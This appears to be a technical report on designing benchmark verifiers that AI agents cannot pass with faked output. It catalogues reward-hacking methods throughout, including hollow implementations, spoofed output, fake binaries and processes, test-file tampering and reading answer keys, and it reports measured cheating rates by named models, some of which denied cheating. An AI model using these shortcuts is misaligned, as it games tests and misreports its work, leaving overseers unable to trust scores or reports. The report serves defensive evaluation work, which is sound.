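# Writing Checks That an AI Agent Cannot Pass with Faked Output

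## What a verifier sees, and how an agent can pass without doing the task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a computer by itself. It issues commands in a terminal, reads the output, and continues until it treats the job as finished. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are collections of automatically scored tasks, and train them on tasks of the same kind. A verifier, a program made up of test scripts and supporting files, usually assigns the score by inspecting what the agent left behind. The score is also called the reward, a term from reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

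The agent can write to most of what the verifier reads, so it can earn the score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anyone who writes verifiers has to plan for crude shortcuts, such as a text file with the expected answer typed into it, as well as elaborate ones.

### One task from instruction to score

In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) describes a task he wrote for Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark for terminal work. The instruction asks the agent to install Windows XP in a virtual machine, with an administrator account named tb-admin, and to leave the machine running at its login screen with a remote display switched on. The agent also gets a container, an isolated Linux system which here holds the XP installation disc as a file. The agent can generally read whatever the author builds into the container. The author also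 writes a reference solution, a script that does the task, to show that the task can be solved and the verifier passed.

The agent then has to unpack the installation disc, add an answer file that suppresses every dialog box, rebuild the disc, start the installation and watch the virtual disk until it passes 1 GB and stops growing. The installation takes 30 to 60 minutes under emulation, and the agent has two hours. Finally, it must restart the virtual machine without the disc.

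The agent leaves behind artifacts, which are whatever the verifier grades. In this task they are a disk image, a running virtual machine and two network services. In other tasks an artifact may be a program or a changed system setting. The benchmark copies the test files into the container and runs them only after the agent has finished. Bercovich's tests searched the disk image for the fingerprints of twelve Windows files. They took a screenshot and required at least 85% similarity to a reference picture of the login screen. They also checked for the account picture that Windows writes to disk only if the setup scripts ran. Each of these conditions is called an assertion, and the agent has to satisfy them all.

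These assertions check only for traces that an installation leaves. The fingerprints alone would prove little, since a disk can hold twelve genuine Windows files and still fail to boot, and a screenshot alone is also weak evidence. Together they are much stronger evidence, but concluding that the agent did the work still means inferring it from the final state.

Sometimes a verifier cannot infer from what it observes whether the agent did the task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Terminal-Bench task that asks the agent to destroy data by overwriting it several times. Ordinary deletion leaves the same observable state inside the container, so no assertion that runs there can distinguish the two. In most tasks, honest and faked work leave different traces somewhere, and the verifier's author must find that difference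 and check for it.

### False accepts and false rejects

A verifier can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| | The verifier passes the run | The verifier fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| **The work meets the task** | Correct accept | False reject |
| **The work does not meet the task** | False accept | Correct reject |

A test that requires a particular software library when the instruction didn't ask for it will produce false rejects. False accepts can happen even when the agent is honest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) found that the agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. Such code may be a sincere attempt; the tests cover less than a reviewer would check.

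*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, defines cheating by its effect: the model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, which makes the measurement invalid. The paper leaves aside whether the agent knew it was cheating. CAISI's *Background* to the same work adds that the evaluator's intent decides what counts as cheating, regardless of what the model understood. This definition is convenient for someone repairing a verifier, who can see that a check accepted the wrong thing without working out what the agent knew.

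### Three routes to a false pass

An agent can fake the artifact, tamper with the grader, or find the answer. The distinction matters because each calls for a different repair.

An agent fakes the artifact when it produces something that satisfies the assertions but lacks the substance the task asked for. On CVE-Bench, a set of security tasks, CAISI found GPT-4o flooding a target server with random data until it stopped responding. The task called for a specially formatted request that exploits a known flaw and sends the server into an infinite loop. The grader checked whether the server had gone down, so the flood passed. Two named kinds of fake are output spoofing, which is writing the expected output directly instead of producing it by the requested work, and the hollow implementation, which is a program that passes all the tests but contains no meaningful logic. Both problems call for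 better assertions.

An agent that tampers with the grader, by changing the tests or something they depend on, can pass however bad its artifact is. CAISI saw several models edit test files on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. None gained from it, because the scoring system restores those files before grading. This protection came from controlling which copy of the tests ran, and more careful assertions could not have provided it.

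An agent that finds the answer instead of working it out is hard to catch for a different reason, because the artifact it submits may be entirely correct. GPT-5 and o3, both OpenAI models, solved some hacking challenges by looking up published walkthroughs. In another case, CAISI learned that agents had found a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. A verifier that compares the submitted string with the right one will pass such a run every time. Whoever writes the check has to keep the answer where the agent can't get it, or ask for something the agent can't produce just by knowing the answer.

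Hamin and Edelman use two categories instead of the three used here. Their "solution contamination" is finding the answer, and their "grader gaming" covers the other two. These categories can overlap. An agent that replaces a system tool with a script that prints the expected lines has faked an artifact, and if the verifier calls that tool, the agent has also tampered with the grader.

### The Terminal Wrench audit

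In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for false passes. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added to each instruction a request to get past the verifier without solving the task as intended. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks without access to the verifier's source. In more than 40,000 trials, 395 tasks showed at least one hack. The researchers attacked those tasks again, with more attempts per task, and confirmed 331 as hackable.

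The dataset contains 6,289 attack runs, of which 4,848 passed the verifier. A model judge (a language model asked to decide whether a run was honest) marked 3,632 of the passing runs (75%) as hacks and the other 1,216 as legitimate solves. The agents had been instructed to cheat, on tasks where an earlier attempt had already succeeded, so the 75% does not estimate how many ordinary passes are false. Zhong and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no false positives. That check does not cover hacks that the judge mistook for honest work.

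The attackers also differed a good deal. Although it was told to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in almost half of its passing runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of its 1,533 passing runs.

Bercovich and colleagues sorted the 3,632 hacks by method:

| Category | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passed the tests with no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Fabricated the expected output |
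| Constraint loophole | 849 | Kept to the letter of the instruction and violated its intent |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Read the verifier's source or an answer key |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaced or patched system tools or standard libraries |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Used a trivial method that happened to pass |
| Mutable input tampering | 322 | Changed shared state through side channels |
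| Keyword gaming | 312 | Inserted dead code to satisfy a text search |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulated timers, counters or scoring |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakened security while reporting compliance |
| Deceptive rationalization | 38 | Presented the exploit as legitimate |

A run can have more than one label, so a hollow program that prints a fabricated result can appear in both of the top rows. The counts add up to 6,447, or nearly 1.8 labels per run. Even so, hollow implementations appear in 62% of the hacks and binary hijacking in 12%. Most attacks produced something the assertions would accept and didn't tamper with the grading system. A different mix of tasks might change the order of the categories, since 241 of the 331 tasks come from SETA, a large set of automatically generated terminal tasks.

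Two papers agree on the number of hacks but not on the number of hackable tasks. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues counted 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, or 16%, including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In October 2026, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues) reported 409 out of 1,860, or 22%, including 47 of the same 89. The task totals differ because the benchmarks share 108 tasks, which the larger total counts twice, but this does not explain the increase in hackable tasks. Both papers report 4,848 passing runs and 3,632 hacks by the same three models, and both find 238 hackable tasks in SETA. The whole increase is in the Terminal-Bench family, which goes from 85 hackable tasks to 171, and it is unclear what changed. The two figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0, 15% and 53%, are too far apart to quote either with confidence, but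 even by the lower overall count, about one task in six has a verifier that an attacker could beat without reading it.

### Hacking on request and hacking unasked

All of this is elicited hacking, meaning that someone told the agent to look for shortcuts. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts that succeed, and it mainly measures how weak a verifier is against a given attacker. The rate at which agents take shortcuts unprompted is separate and depends on the model and the opportunity as well as the verifier.

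In June 2025, METR drew attention to AI systems that hack their reward without being asked to. According to Zhong and colleagues, METR found that o3 did this in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. METR concluded that the systems were aware they were going against the user's intentions and cheated anyway. Other evaluations from that period found much lower rates. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old logs and found successful cheating in at most 0.3% of logs on two well-known benchmarks and in 4.8% on CVE-Bench. These figures are lower bounds on successful cheating, and CAISI saw far more attempts than successes.

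Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%.

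*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) provides the most useful figures for terminal tasks. The researchers put a folder named admin, containing the task's reference solution and tests, into the container of each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. File-system monitors logged every read or write of these files, so no judge had to interpret the run. With the task prompt unchanged, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the planted files in 47.7% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 34.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 30.7% and Kimi K3 in 22.7%. A general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. An explicit order not to read the folder brought three models to zero and left Gemini at 16.3%.

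It is debatable whether all of those runs are hacking. The README in the folder names the contents and, as printed, does not forbid reading them. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, but that run still counts as hacking. The figures also miss a great deal, because Roth and colleagues record only access to the planted files and would score a hollow implementation as clean if the agent never opened them. They also tried four of the models on two other tests. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instruction and an agent can pass only by special-casing them, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, none exceeded 2%. A rate of spontaneous hacking therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and someone writing a check cannot assume it will hold for a new task.

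Bercovich argues that a benchmark has to resist gaming even if the models under test behave well. That seems right for anyone writing a check, because the next model may exploit a weak assertion that the current one did not.

### What false accepts do to scores and to training

The effect on a score is simple arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the agent really does the task, *r* the share of those that the verifier wrongly fails, and *f* the share of the remaining runs that it wrongly passes. The reported score is

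*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

Suppose *r* is 5% and *f* is 20%. An agent that truly solves 40% of the tasks scores 50%. One that solves 10% scores 27.5%, and about two thirds of its passes are false. So false accepts inflate weak agents' scores the most, and they do the most harm on hard tasks, where honest solves are rare. Holding *f* constant understates that harm, because Roth and colleagues found that agents tend to hack more on harder tasks. *f* also differs between models, so a model can rank higher because it is more willing to cheat. CAISI likewise complains that loopholes penalise models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

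In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating it detected. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Counting the cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, which is outside the range in which METR trusts its test.

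Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a shortcut that passes once appears more often in later attempts and is rewarded again. A false accept therefore trains the agent to do the wrong thing, whereas a false reject wastes good work and slows learning. The habit may also spread beyond the original task. Zhong and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking learned in training spread to broader misaligned behaviour. Zeng and colleagues expect that repaired verifiers would give a model less to gain from hacking during training, but leave testing this to future work.

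## Choosing checks that only finished work can satisfy

Fixing most of the hacks in the Terminal Wrench audit requires better assertions. To choose them, the check's author can start with a claim, a plain sentence about what will be true once the agent has finished. The author then lists the assertions meant to establish the claim and, for each one, works out which artifact would satisfy it with the least work. If producing that artifact takes far less work than the task, the assertion is weak, and the author has to replace it or add others that the same artifact would fail.

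### From a claim to a set of assertions

Suppose a task asks the agent to make a service wait for a disk at boot. The claim to test is that the service will not start until the disk is mounted. If the check only searches the service's configuration file for a certain line, an agent can pass by typing that line anywhere in the file, even where it has no effect. An author who has written the claim down can see this gap before any agent finds it.

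Let *C* be the claim and *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ the assertions. The verifier passes a run when every *A*ᵢ holds. If *C* implies each *A*ᵢ, then every assertion is necessary for the claim, and the verifier never fails correct work. If *A*₁ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ implies *C*, then the set is sufficient, and the verifier never passes bad work. The author can test whether an assertion is necessary by looking for a correct solution that would fail it. Sufficiency is a property of the whole set, and authors can rarely prove it because nobody has a complete list of what an agent might leave behind. The practical aim is a set of assertions for which even the easiest passing artifact takes about as much effort to produce as honest work.

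A language model can write a thousand-line log in seconds, so length and detail are poor evidence that the agent did anything. A report of success takes even less effort. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on a benchmark that gives an agent 5 to 15 successive engineering requests on one codebase. (This is a different team from Zeng and colleagues, who published the October audit.) When an agent reported a step complete and named no shortcoming, the verifier still failed the step 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

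Each added assertion gives a run one more condition to meet, so it can only reduce false accepts and increase false rejects. Each addition therefore needs a reason. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) contains instructions for agents that check their own work, which also suit people writing verifiers. The agent must use the smallest sufficient set of checks and, for each new check, name the condition it covers and the observation that would separate a pass from a fail.

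*Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, requires, at minimum, that a verifier pass correct candidates and fail wrong ones. Its rules forbid using an error handler to suppress a failed judgment. That mistake is easy to make, and a test that catches every exception and continues will pass an artifact that crashes.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) calls a check a "proxy" if a wrong answer could also pass it. Its examples are checking only that a program ran, that its output has the right shape, or that some derived property is correct. A row count, for instance, is a proxy for a table's contents. The paper recommends running the deliverable through the same command or interface that its user would use, and recomputing the expected answer from the specification without reusing the agent's logic. It also warns about boundary inputs, one of several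 targets being silently skipped, and requirements met on screen but not in storage.

*ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, has a task where the screen can mislead in this way. The agent must set the filters of an invoices table to late payments in euros. Two similar tables sit beside it, and the filters take effect only when the agent clicks the invoices table's Apply button. The verifier checks the committed state, and the task file lists negative cases, which are nearby states that must not count as success. Writing such a list is an easy way to find gaps in any verifier, because each near miss must make at least one assertion fail.

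The procedure also gives a reason to keep instructions short. Bercovich sees every extra word as a chance to add a detail the tests might miss. An author who cannot name the assertion that checks a requirement should write one or cut the requirement.

### Rebuilding the checks for a virtual display

SETA task 1219 concerns a server that runs browser tests and takes screenshots at 1920×1080, 1280×720 and 800×600. The agent has to install and configure a dummy driver for X11, a display system used on Linux, so that a display can exist in memory without a monitor. The instruction defines success by the output of xrandr, a tool that lists a display's resolutions, which must show all three for display number 99.

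Zeng and colleagues describe three independent ways in which agents passed without setting up a display:

- **Fake packages.** The agent built packages that had the names of the required driver and utilities but no working contents. The package manager reported them as installed.
- **A fake process.** The agent started a process that did nothing but had the command line of a display server. It also wrote marker files so that the startup script appeared to succeed.
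- **A fake binary.** The agent replaced xrandr with a shell script that printed the three resolutions.

Each fake reproduces a trace that a working display would normally leave: an entry in a package list, an entry in a process list, or a few lines of text. As Zhong and colleagues note, checking that xrandr is a real binary would not stop the other fakes. Patching one fake at a time always leaves others possible, so it is better to design the check around the claim it is meant to verify. Here the claim is that a program can connect to display 99, switch it to each of the three resolutions, draw on it and capture the result at that size. Both papers present this task for its exploits, and the repair below is this report's suggestion.

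The verifier should begin by connecting to display 99 with its own client and reading the list of resolutions. This excludes all three known fakes, because the verifier never runs the script in place of xrandr, and neither the idle process nor the empty packages can answer an X11 request. The simplest fake that still passes is a small program that accepts a connection and sends back a prepared list, which a capable agent could write.

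So the verifier should switch the display to each resolution in turn and read back the screen's size. A prepared list of resolutions fails this check, and so does a real but misconfigured server that advertises a resolution it cannot use. A fake can still pass by storing the last size the verifier requested and returning it.

To exclude that fake, the verifier has to draw on the screen. At each resolution, it can fill the screen with coloured blocks in positions chosen for that run, capture the screen, and check the image's dimensions and colours, including the corners. A program that doesn't store what is drawn will fail. A real browser makes a better test than a small test client because it uses much more of the X11 protocol and is what the server is meant to run. To pass these checks, a fake would have to accept windows, store their pixels and return them at three sizes, which is most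 of what a display server does.

To rule out marker files created without a successful start, the verifier stops the display, confirms that it can no longer connect, runs the startup script and repeats the earlier checks. Without the connection check, the old server might still be answering. Restarting also catches an agent that launched the display by hand and left the script broken. A separate verifier receives copied files but no running processes, so it has to start the display itself anyway.

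Another genuine display server, such as Xvfb, could pass all the checks so far. It also draws into memory, but it does not use the dummy driver. Accepting it would be a mistake here because the instruction asks for that driver. To prevent this, the verifier can identify the process at the other end of its connection, which drew the picture, and confirm that it has loaded the driver file. A task author who cares only about screenshots should instead remove the driver from the instruction, in line with Bercovich's rule that tests should verify outcomes, not implementations.

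You can now remove any assertions in the old verifier that look for package or process names, because the new checks cover what those assertions were meant to establish. A package check would also fail an agent that compiled the driver from source. The agent could still have altered something the verifier relies on, such as a library that the verifier's client loads, and better assertions cannot remove that risk.

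### Weak checks from the audit and their repairs

Zeng and colleagues list five more cases in which a verifier's checks did not match the requirement, but they give no repairs for them. The first five repairs in the table are therefore this report's suggestions, and the other three come from Zeng and colleagues.

| Weak check | What it accepted | Stronger check | Source of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
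| Search a service's configuration for a mount directive | The directive inside a comment, with the boot dependencies unchanged | Read the dependencies the service manager has loaded, then make the mount fail and confirm that the service does not start | Suggested here |
| Compare disk health reports with the expected ones | A script that ignored the diagnostic data and chose its report from names such as healthy_ssd and failing_hdd | Run the script on the same data under neutral names, then on healthy and failing data with the names swapped | Suggested here |
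| Confirm that a cloned disk image exists and matches the original byte for byte | A hard link, which is a second name for the same file | Change a byte in the clone and confirm that the original stays the same | Suggested here |
| Compare a shell script's output and exit code, where the script should work in the dash shell | A script that restarted itself under bash | Run the script under dash on a system without bash | Suggested here |
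| Compare the network endpoints in a report with a known list | Endpoints copied from the application's source, with no traffic captured | Have the application contact addresses that exist only at run time, and require those in the report | Suggested here |
| Search logs for messages that worker processes have shut down (SETA 1301) | Messages that the agent's program had fabricated | Observe how long the workers live and whether their manager cleans up after them | Zeng and colleagues |
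| Shallow checks on device reports, recovered files and captured frames (SETA 778, 981 and 1254) | Fabricated reports, files containing only a marker, and synthetic media | Run the submitted program, or compare its output with an independently derived answer | Zeng and colleagues |
| Check an image classifier's answers without tying them to image content (pytorch-model-cli) | Answers looked up by filename | Check that the answers depend on the content of the images | Zeng and colleagues |

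Bercovich and colleagues would probably label the comment as keyword gaming and the disk script as a hollow implementation. The hard link and the restarted shell look more like constraint loopholes, since both satisfy the wording of a requirement but defeat its purpose. These labels help when counting attacks, but it is more useful to see that each suggested repair changes the situation so that real and faked work produce different results. If the mount fails, a service that depends on it stops, while one that only has a comment in its configuration keeps running. Writing to one file changes the contents under both names if they are hard links, while two separate copies would then differ.

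Often more than one check would work. The verifier could also expose the hard link by comparing the two files' inode numbers, which identify files on a Linux disk. Writing a byte tests the claim more directly, because the purpose of a clone is that changes to one image do not affect the other. The write test also correctly passes a copy-on-write clone, which shares storage with the original until somebody writes to it.

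The network endpoints task needs to change along with its verifier. If the source code contains every endpoint, an agent can produce a correct list without capturing any traffic. Requiring a capture file as well would add little, because the agent can fabricate one from the same list. If the application receives addresses only while running, the agent has a reason to observe it. A correct list still wouldn't prove that the agent captured packets, since it might find the addresses in the application's memory. That is acceptable if the task's author only wants a list of actual endpoints, but testing packet capture specifically is harder.

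The fix to the disk check also has limits. Neutral filenames stop a script from looking up answers by filename, but the script could still recognise a serial number in the diagnostic data. Preventing this requires testing the script on data the agent has not seen.

In the October work, a language model wrote the repairs, with instructions to prefer checking behaviour over searching source text. Zeng and colleagues chose this partly to avoid failing honest agents, since a behavioural check can pass a correct approach that nobody had tried before. A text search accepts the right words in the wrong place and rejects a correct solution that uses different words.

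### When one repair leads to the next attack

SETA task 1301 took four repairs. The agent has to fix a Python program that manages worker processes. The program must forward a termination signal to its workers, give them time to shut down, kill any that do not respond, and clean up after those that have exited. The original checks relied on logs, and an attacking model passed by faking the shutdown messages. The first repair made the checks observe the processes directly instead.

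The attacker could read the repaired verifier, and in its next submission it rewrote the stubborn worker to exit on request, so the manager no longer had to stop anything by force. The repair model then required the workers to be children of the current manager, and the stubborn worker to stay alive until shortly before the deadline for forcing it to stop. The attacker responded by launching substitute processes whose command lines contained the expected worker paths. Once the verifier examined how each worker handled signals, the attacker generated replacement workers that mimicked the tested behaviour.

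The last repair stopped the manager from modifying the original worker scripts, and three more attacks then failed. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 could read the verifier. It hacked the original task in all three attempts and the repaired version in none of three, and it solved both versions honestly every time. These samples are small, but they suggest that the repairs blocked the hacks without making the task impossible.

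The claim in this task is about how one program treats others, but the submitted code could replace those other programs. Asking for the easiest artifact that would pass would have exposed the problem early, because it is easier to supply a worker that follows commands than to manage one that doesn't. The same weakness can affect checks on a backup tool that supplies its own database or a client that supplies its own server, so the verifier's author has to supply whatever the program is supposed to act on.

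### Four designs from *Multi-step SWE*

Zeng, Liu and Lin aimed to design each check so that only a working implementation would pass. They describe four techniques that also apply to other kinds of task.

**A check can query the running system.** One task is to take CityVoice, a web application, through 13 upgrades of the Rails framework and the Ruby language. A project's Gemfile lists the library versions it requires, and an agent can edit that list in seconds without making the application work. The verifier therefore boots the application and reads the Rails version from the running program. To pass, the agent has to get the new framework to load with the existing code.

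The same task asks the agent to remove deprecated functions, which still work but which the framework's developers plan to withdraw. Rails warns when an application uses them. An attack on an early verifier passed the deprecation check by turning the warnings off in the configuration. The check could not distinguish an application that no longer used deprecated functions from one whose warnings were off. Zeng, Liu and Lin now capture the warnings inside the running process, where configuration cannot turn them off.

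Any check that something is absent has this weakness, whether it looks for warnings, errors or leaked data. An author can test such a check by planting one deprecated call and confirming that the check finds it. Even a reliable check covers only code that runs during grading, so it will miss a deprecated call in an unused branch. The benchmark's migration tasks also include static checks with standard tools, which can examine code that never runs.

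**Include cases that must fail.** Another task is to write an interpreter for the Lua programming language. Test programs often check their results with an assert function, which should stop the program with an error if a condition is false. If the agent's version of assert never raises an error, all of these programs run to the end and appear to pass, so the verifier also includes programs that a correct interpreter must stop with an error.

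Tests that expect an error need to be run alongside ordinary programs, because an interpreter that always stops would pass all of them. They should also check the kind of error, because an interpreter might reject a program only because the interpreter lacks some unrelated feature. In the Lua 5.4 step, the instruction requires the agent's interpreter to match the reference interpreter's output and errors, so it is fair for the verifier to compare both.

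The technique also works outside programming languages. A login service should refuse a wrong password, a firewall should block a forbidden port, and a file checker should reject a damaged file. If a test only includes inputs that should be accepted, the easiest way to pass it is often to write a program that accepts everything. That program will fail if the test includes even one input that should be rejected.

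**A check is harder to fake if it gives credit only when all the values are right.** A CSS layout engine works out how the elements of a web page should appear. The correct value of the `display` property is "block" for most elements, so a program that always outputs "block" gets most of these values right. The benchmark's verifier credits an element only if all of its layout values are correct.

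If a page has 100 elements with ten values each, and a fixed guess gets exactly seven of the ten values right in every element, a verifier that counts correct values would award 70% for no layout work. A verifier that counts only fully correct elements would award nothing. The verifier's author can measure the score available without doing the work by grading an empty output, a constant output and a copy of the input. If any of them scores well, the unit of credit is too small.

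However, the score does not show partial progress. Bercovich would like tests to give something like a letter grade, so that evaluators can see how quality improves over time. Tests can give partial credit without rewarding guesses if each unit of credit requires a piece of work that a guess cannot complete.

**Checks can use cases that the starting code fails.** Each step in *Multi-step SWE* begins with the code the agent left after the previous one. The verifier tests new requirements with cases that this code fails, so an agent gets no credit for leaving the code unchanged.

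Any author can apply this by running the verifier before the agent has done any work and looking at each assertion's result, not just whether the run fails overall. If nine of ten assertions already pass, a fake only has to satisfy the tenth. An assertion that passes on the untouched system may still be useful if it protects something the agent must not break, which is why most of the benchmark's verifiers re-test earlier behaviour. An assertion that passes before the work is done and protects nothing can be removed.

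The evidence for these techniques comes mostly from practice. Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked their own verifiers during development, added a check after each successful attack, and tested the new check on both the attack and the reference solutions. They give examples of attacks they blocked but don't measure how much each technique contributed. The logic of each technique is still easy to verify. For example, a program that never reports an error will fail a test that requires one, whatever model wrote it.

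### Combining independent evidence

Sometimes no single observation comes close to proving the claim, and the author has to combine several weaker ones. How much the combination adds depends on whether one fake can satisfy more than one check. Bercovich recalls a task about Linux permissions with two groups of tests. One group tested who could perform the operations, and the other inspected the permission settings. He asked how far they were testing the same thing. If the right users can perform the right operations and everyone else cannot, tests of the settings add little and may reject an arrangement that works.

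His own Windows XP task combines different kinds of evidence. The tests look for twelve system files and the tb-admin account picture on the disk, and match a screenshot against reference pictures of the login screen. An interrupted installation might leave all twelve files but no login screen, and a default installation might reach the login screen but lack the account, so an honest agent that made either mistake would fail.

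A dishonest agent might be able to pass these checks without installing Windows. It can get Windows system files from the installation disc. If it can also obtain or reconstruct the account picture, it can put everything the disk checks require into a disk image that does not boot. A small program could then serve a still picture of a login screen over the remote display connection. That picture would have to be close enough to references the agent has not seen, which may be difficult. This attack comes from asking what is the easiest artifact to make that would pass the checks as Bercovich describes them; he does not describe the attack himself.

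None of those checks confirms that the screenshot shows the installation on the submitted disk. Even an honest run could produce a mismatch. An agent might install Windows successfully on a second disk image, leave the machine running from that image, and submit a damaged first attempt at the required path. The disk checks and the screenshot would then both be accurate, but about different installations. The account picture also doesn't establish that tb-admin has the administrator rights the instruction asks for.

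A quick improvement is to click the account name over the remote display and confirm that the screen responds as Windows would. This rules out a still picture or a frozen machine. A stronger check is to copy the disk image, boot it in the verifier's own virtual machine, log in as tb-admin and do something only an administrator can do. This would test the screen, disk and account together as parts of one working system. The original screenshot is still necessary because the agent also had to leave its own machine running.

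These additions have drawbacks. Logging in requires a known password, so the instruction would have to specify one or ask for none. Starting Windows under emulation also lengthens a run that was already slow. Bercovich's task never entered the official Terminal-Bench 1.0 dataset because it took too long and complicated the logistics. For a benchmark with many tasks, the click may be the better choice.

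### When the final state cannot settle the claim

A verifier may miss evidence because it looks in the wrong place. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* lists histories, backups and logs among the blind spots. If a task asks the agent to remove a password from a code repository, the current files may be clean while an earlier version still contains the password. The final state is enough to check the removal, provided the verifier searches the repository's whole history.

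Other claims are about behaviour over time. To check that the process manager waits before using force, the verifier can run it and watch, since no file it leaves behind could establish this. Bercovich finds that tasks that ask for software tend to be more verifiable than tasks that ask for an answer. Unlike an answer, a program can be run again under conditions that the task author controls.

The hardest claims to check are about one-time actions that left no trace. For example, one Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file's data with several passes of the shred command. Ordinary deletion normally removes the file's name and leaves its data on the disk until something else overwrites it, but a verifier inside the container cannot tell whether the agent shredded the file or only deleted it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks require redesigning the evaluation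 infrastructure itself.

If a check searches the agent's command history for the word "shred", the agent can pass it just by adding a line with that word to the history file. Even a genuine entry would not show that the command finished or that it acted on the right file.

The container may also prevent an honest agent from finishing the task. Docker, a common container system, usually keeps files that came with the container image in a read-only layer. When a program writes to such a file, Docker copies the file and changes only the copy. If the author built the sensitive file into the image, an agent can run the right command and overwrite only the copy. The original data would still be on the host machine, and the claim that the agent destroyed it would be false.

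The evaluator could redesign the task by putting the file on a small virtual disk whose raw contents the verifier can read. After the agent finishes, the verifier searches the disk for the original data. Ordinary deletion would usually leave that data in place, so this check distinguishes deletion from overwriting. It cannot count the overwriting passes, because each pass replaces the data from the one before. To count them, the evaluator would need a record of every write to the disk, kept somewhere the agent cannot alter.

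Asking the agent for a program makes this easier. The agent would submit a secure deletion tool, and the verifier would run it on its own disk while recording the writes. That tests whether the agent can write a tool that overwrites data correctly, which is a slightly different skill from using shred on one file.

The author can also change the claim. Terminal-Bench's rubric, as Bercovich quotes it, does not let a task require a particular editor, because the benchmark grades outcomes, not process. Overwriting a file several times is also a process. The desired outcome is that the data cannot be recovered, and searching the raw disk tests that much more closely than counting passes would. If the author can neither read the disk nor record the writes, the author should drop the task, because a check that the file is gone would also pass ordinary deletion.

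## Keeping the agent's files from deciding the result

A sound assertion can still pass bad work if the agent controls something the assertion depends on. For example, a test that requires two matrices to match will accept any matrix once the agent replaces the function that compares them. The author of a verifier therefore has to list everything the result depends on and make sure the agent cannot write to any of it.

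### What the agent can write to

In the simplest arrangement, the benchmark runs the verifier in the container the agent has just used. A script starts a Python interpreter, which starts a test runner such as pytest. The runner loads the tests and the libraries they need, opens the agent's files and compares them with the expected answers. The script then writes the score to a reward file, which the benchmark reads. An agent with root access (full administrator rights) can alter almost every part of this process.

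A separate verifier runs in a fresh container, and the benchmark copies only the agent's named outputs into it. This removes most of the agent's opportunities to influence the result, but some return if the verifier has to run code the agent wrote.

| The result depends on | In a shared container | In a separate container |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | The agent can edit them in advance | Submitted code can edit them during grading if it has permission |
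| System tools and the interpreter | The agent can replace them | A replacement arrives only if the list of outputs includes it |
| Libraries | The agent can edit the installed files | Submitted code can alter them in memory if it shares a process with the tests |
| Test runner and its settings | The agent can replace or reconfigure the runner | A settings file can arrive among the agent's outputs |
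| Expected answers | The agent can read any that are present while it works | Submitted code can read them if it has permission |
| Reward file | The agent can write it early, or leave a process that writes it later | Submitted code can write it if it has permission |

Terminal-Bench copies in the tests only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read them while it works, but it can still tamper with them. Zeng and colleagues' collection of publicly documented exploits includes a background process that waits for the test script to appear and then replaces it.

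### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying mistakes into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent reads the benchmark's code, lists the flaws, and builds an attack meant to score as high as possible without solving any task. The attack may not change the benchmark beforehand and may use only what a model could see and do during a normal run.

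| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment or a process | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs text from the agent as code | NetArena, AgentBench |
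| Judge prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions to a model judge | None |
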